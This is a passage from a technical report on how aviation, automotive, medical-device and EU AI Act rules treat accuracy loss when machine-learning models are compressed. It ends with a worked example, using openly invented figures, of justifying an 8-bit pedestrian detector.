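They also describe a version for object detectors, which they have not tested on a detector. It shifts the corners of each predicted box by ε in the most damaging direction, recalculates average precision and finds the largest ε that still meets the requirement.

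### Aviation rules still in draft

EASA is now turning its guidance into rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes as the first part of a two-stage proposal. In June 2026 it released a draft third issue of the concept paper, which adds further AI techniques and more highly automated systems and was open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

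The industry standard is also unfinished. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, is writing it under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, gave a target publication date of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives 31 December 2026, and *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) confirms that the standard was still a draft on 2 October.

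The draft sets one firm limit, on where a model can be used rather than on its accuracy. Aviation engineers grade software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it has no effect on safety. The first issue of the standard will cover nothing above level C. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA will also exclude levels A and B at first. A company therefore cannot use this route to put a compressed model in the most critical functions, however little accuracy the model loses.

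The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides case by case. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a Collins Aerospace function that recommends cruising altitudes using a compact neural network instead of a more demanding algorithm. One of the paper's three authors works for Collins. The pilot makes the decision, so the function is only level D. Collins submitted a description of the network, its training and its test results, and agreed with the FAA on what evidence would show compliance. Deciding case by case can produce a limit suited to the product, but other companies cannot assume that the FAA would accept the same limit from them.

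### Road vehicles

Three standards are most relevant to a car's pedestrian detector. ISO charges for the full text of two of them, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, so only previews and outside accounts of those two are free to read.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken but the system is not good enough for the situation, as when a detector misses people in glare. The manufacturer identifies conditions that could trigger such behaviour, sets acceptance criteria for the remaining risk and chooses validation targets, such as a distance to drive without a certain kind of failure. One possible criterion is that the new system must be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. The standard does not prescribe a single acceptable level of risk for all cars, or a permitted accuracy loss from compression.

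Borg and colleagues, who wrote the safety case for the simulated braking system SMIRK, describe ISO 21448 as high-level guidance that engineers must work out in detail for each case. Their own team set the limits of 93% detection and 7% misses.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies the same approach to AI. It calls for safety requirements for the AI system and an evidence-backed argument that the system meets them. UL 4600, a US standard for automated vehicles, also requires a safety case but sets no minimum level of safety performance.

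These standards can apply to a compressed model even if they have no rule about compression, because the compressed model is the one that runs in the car. If the acceptance criterion is at most one harmful miss per 10 million kilometres, the compressed model has to meet it, regardless of how the reference model performed. Comparing the two models is useful mainly for showing how much of the earlier safety evidence still applies.

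### Medical devices in the United States

In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new application to change a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer can avoid a new application with a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes for the FDA to review together with the device.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains what a change control plan for AI software should include. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan describes the changes, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact. The manufacturer can then make each covered change without a new application. The guidance also explains when a modification still requires a new application (Brown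 and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

Compressing a model changes the software that produces the diagnosis, so a manufacturer should treat compression as a modification even without retraining. The manufacturer can have a plan that covers the change in advance, for example one that allows an 8-bit version for a portable scanner if it passes a stated test. Without such a plan, the manufacturer has to judge whether compression could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In both cases the manufacturer has to validate the compressed version again, because the earlier tests used different weights.

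The evidence for a duty to report results by patient group is weaker. In a bulletin about the guidance, the FDA says that digital health technologies should meet the needs of diverse populations. This supports testing each group separately but sets no limit for any group. The guidance is also not binding. Knobbe Martens, a law firm, quotes the FDA's statement that such documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities".

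An authorised plan has more force. If it allows sensitivity to fall by at most 0.5 points in each age group, the manufacturer cannot use it to release a version that loses 0.8 points in one group. The plan fixes this limit only for that device. FDA reviewers likewise assess non-inferiority margins for drug trials one product at a time.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to perform consistently throughout their life and to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the Act does not define. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the company measured it.

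If a company declares an accuracy of 95% in its instructions, measured on the reference model, but sells a compressed model with an accuracy of 94.2%, the instructions are wrong, even if the company calls the loss negligible. The Act also requires the instructions to give, where appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups of people. That could reveal some uneven losses, but the requirement does not cover accuracy on pedestrians in the dark, because darkness is a condition and not a group of people.

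Compressing a system already on the market can count as a "substantial modification", which requires a new conformity assessment. It does if the original assessment did not cover the change and the change affects compliance with the Act's requirements. Companies therefore have an incentive to describe compression in advance, as they do with the FDA's plans.

The EU has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes rules for cars and aircraft, but Article 15 does not apply to them directly. EASA presents its 2025 proposal as aviation's response to the Act. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the requirements apply directly to many medical devices. The original deadlines were 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027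 and August 2028 at the latest.

### Does any regime set the limit?

| | Change after training | Permitted accuracy loss | Results for each condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper | Document, assess and verify again; names pruning and quantization | Company sets tolerances | All pairs of operating conditions |
| ISO 21448 | The system in the car must meet the acceptance criteria | Manufacturer sets the criteria | Conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour |
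| FDA change control plans | Covered changes need no new application | Manufacturer proposes a limit and the FDA reviews it | Encouraged in general terms |
| EU AI Act | Unforeseen changes that affect compliance need a new assessment | None; company declares its accuracy | Groups of people, where appropriate |

None of the standards or regulators covered here sets a percentage for how much accuracy a model may lose through compression, so the developer has to justify one. The closest equivalents are aviation authorities' limits on how critical a model's task can be and FDA plans, which can set a limit for an individual device.

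Some vehicle rules also set a pass mark for the finished car. As issued in 2024, the US safety standard for automatic emergency braking, FMVSS No. 127, requires a car to avoid hitting a pedestrian dummy in specified tests, some in daylight and some in darkness. A car with a compressed detector has to meet the same requirement in each condition. But a few runs with a dummy cannot reliably detect a small loss in performance, because a system that fails in 5% of encounters would still pass ten independent runs about 60% of the time.

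### Should regulators fix a number?

The main argument against setting a fixed limit on accuracy loss is that the same loss can cause very different amounts of harm. In the earlier risk calculation, the budget rose from 0.04 to 0.14 points when hazardous encounters became half as frequent. One percentage for all systems would be too strict for some and too lax for others. EASA (2026) makes the related argument that the effort spent on assurance should be proportionate to the risk and to how far people rely on the system. A fixed limit would probably also be based on what compression can achieve, as the targets in MLPerf Automotive are, and quantization software would compress models as far as the limit allowed.

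However, developers save money by choosing a loose limit, and they can choose it after seeing the results. None of the 16 claims in Singh's audit had a margin declared in advance. An assessor who thinks a limit is too loose has no official figure to compare it with. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines yet name the tools and methods for meeting EASA's objectives. A fixed official limit would at least let an assessor reject a model without winning an argument about statistics.

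It would be better for regulators to set the acceptable harm and the statistical confidence, and for developers to calculate the accuracy-loss budget from them. How many missed pedestrians to accept is a public question, and pedestrians have no say in a carmaker's internal limit. But the carmaker knows best how often its system encounters a hazard and what happens after a miss. The regulator would still have to check those figures, since a carmaker could loosen its budget by assuming that hazards are rare.

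### A sample justification

The following example uses invented figures for an 8-bit pedestrian detector in an emergency braking system. A person drives the car and can also brake. The written justification would contain these steps:

1. Identify the reference model, the exact compressed file, the quantization settings, the calibration images, the chip and the confidence threshold.
2. Describe the use. The system brakes for pedestrians at up to 60 km/h, by day and night, but not in snow.
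3. Derive the permitted miss rate. The carmaker accepts one harmful miss per 10 million kilometres and expects one hazardous encounter per 10,000 kilometres. Its studies show that drivers prevent 90% of the collisions that a miss would otherwise cause. The detector may therefore miss the pedestrian in 0.001/(1 − 0.9), or 1%, of encounters.
4. Subtract the reference model's miss rate in each condition. In large earlier tests it was at most 0.3% by day, 0.4% at night on lit roads and 0.6% at night on unlit roads. The budgets are therefore 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 points.
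5. Fix the test before running it. Both models process recordings of 4,000 new encounters in each condition, and each encounter counts as one case. The compressed model must pass a non-inferiority test in every condition.
6. Report the detections lost and gained, and examine every lost one.
7. Test the braking system on the car's own computer, with separate limits for response time and needless braking.
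8. List the changes that would require a new justification, such as another chip, new quantization settings or use in snow.

The results of step 6 might look like this. The highest plausible loss is the measured loss plus 1.645 standard errors.

| Condition | Lost | Gained | Measured loss (points) | Highest plausible loss (points) | Budget (points) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 5 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.7 | Pass |
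| Night, lit road | 9 | 4 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.6 | Pass |
| Night, unlit road | 16 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.4 | Fail |

The carmaker cannot claim that the compressed model is safe enough on unlit roads, because the true loss there could plausibly be 0.48 points, even though the measured loss is within the budget. The average loss over all 12,000 encounters is only 0.16 points. The test was large enough, since at the 0.5% flip rate seen on unlit roads, about 1,900 encounters would give a compressed model with no true loss an 80% chance of passing.

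The carmaker could restore the most sensitive layers to 16 bits and test the new version on encounters it has not used before. It should also examine the 16 lost detections. If most of them were missed people in dark clothes beyond the reach of the headlights, that combination needs its own condition and budget.

An assessor should look hardest at the 90% figure in step 3. Drivers see less on unlit roads, and an average over all roads would hide this. If drivers prevent only 80% of the collisions there, the permitted miss rate falls to 0.5%. The reference model's rate could be as high as 0.6%, so its approval for unlit roads would be in doubt and no budget would be left for compression.
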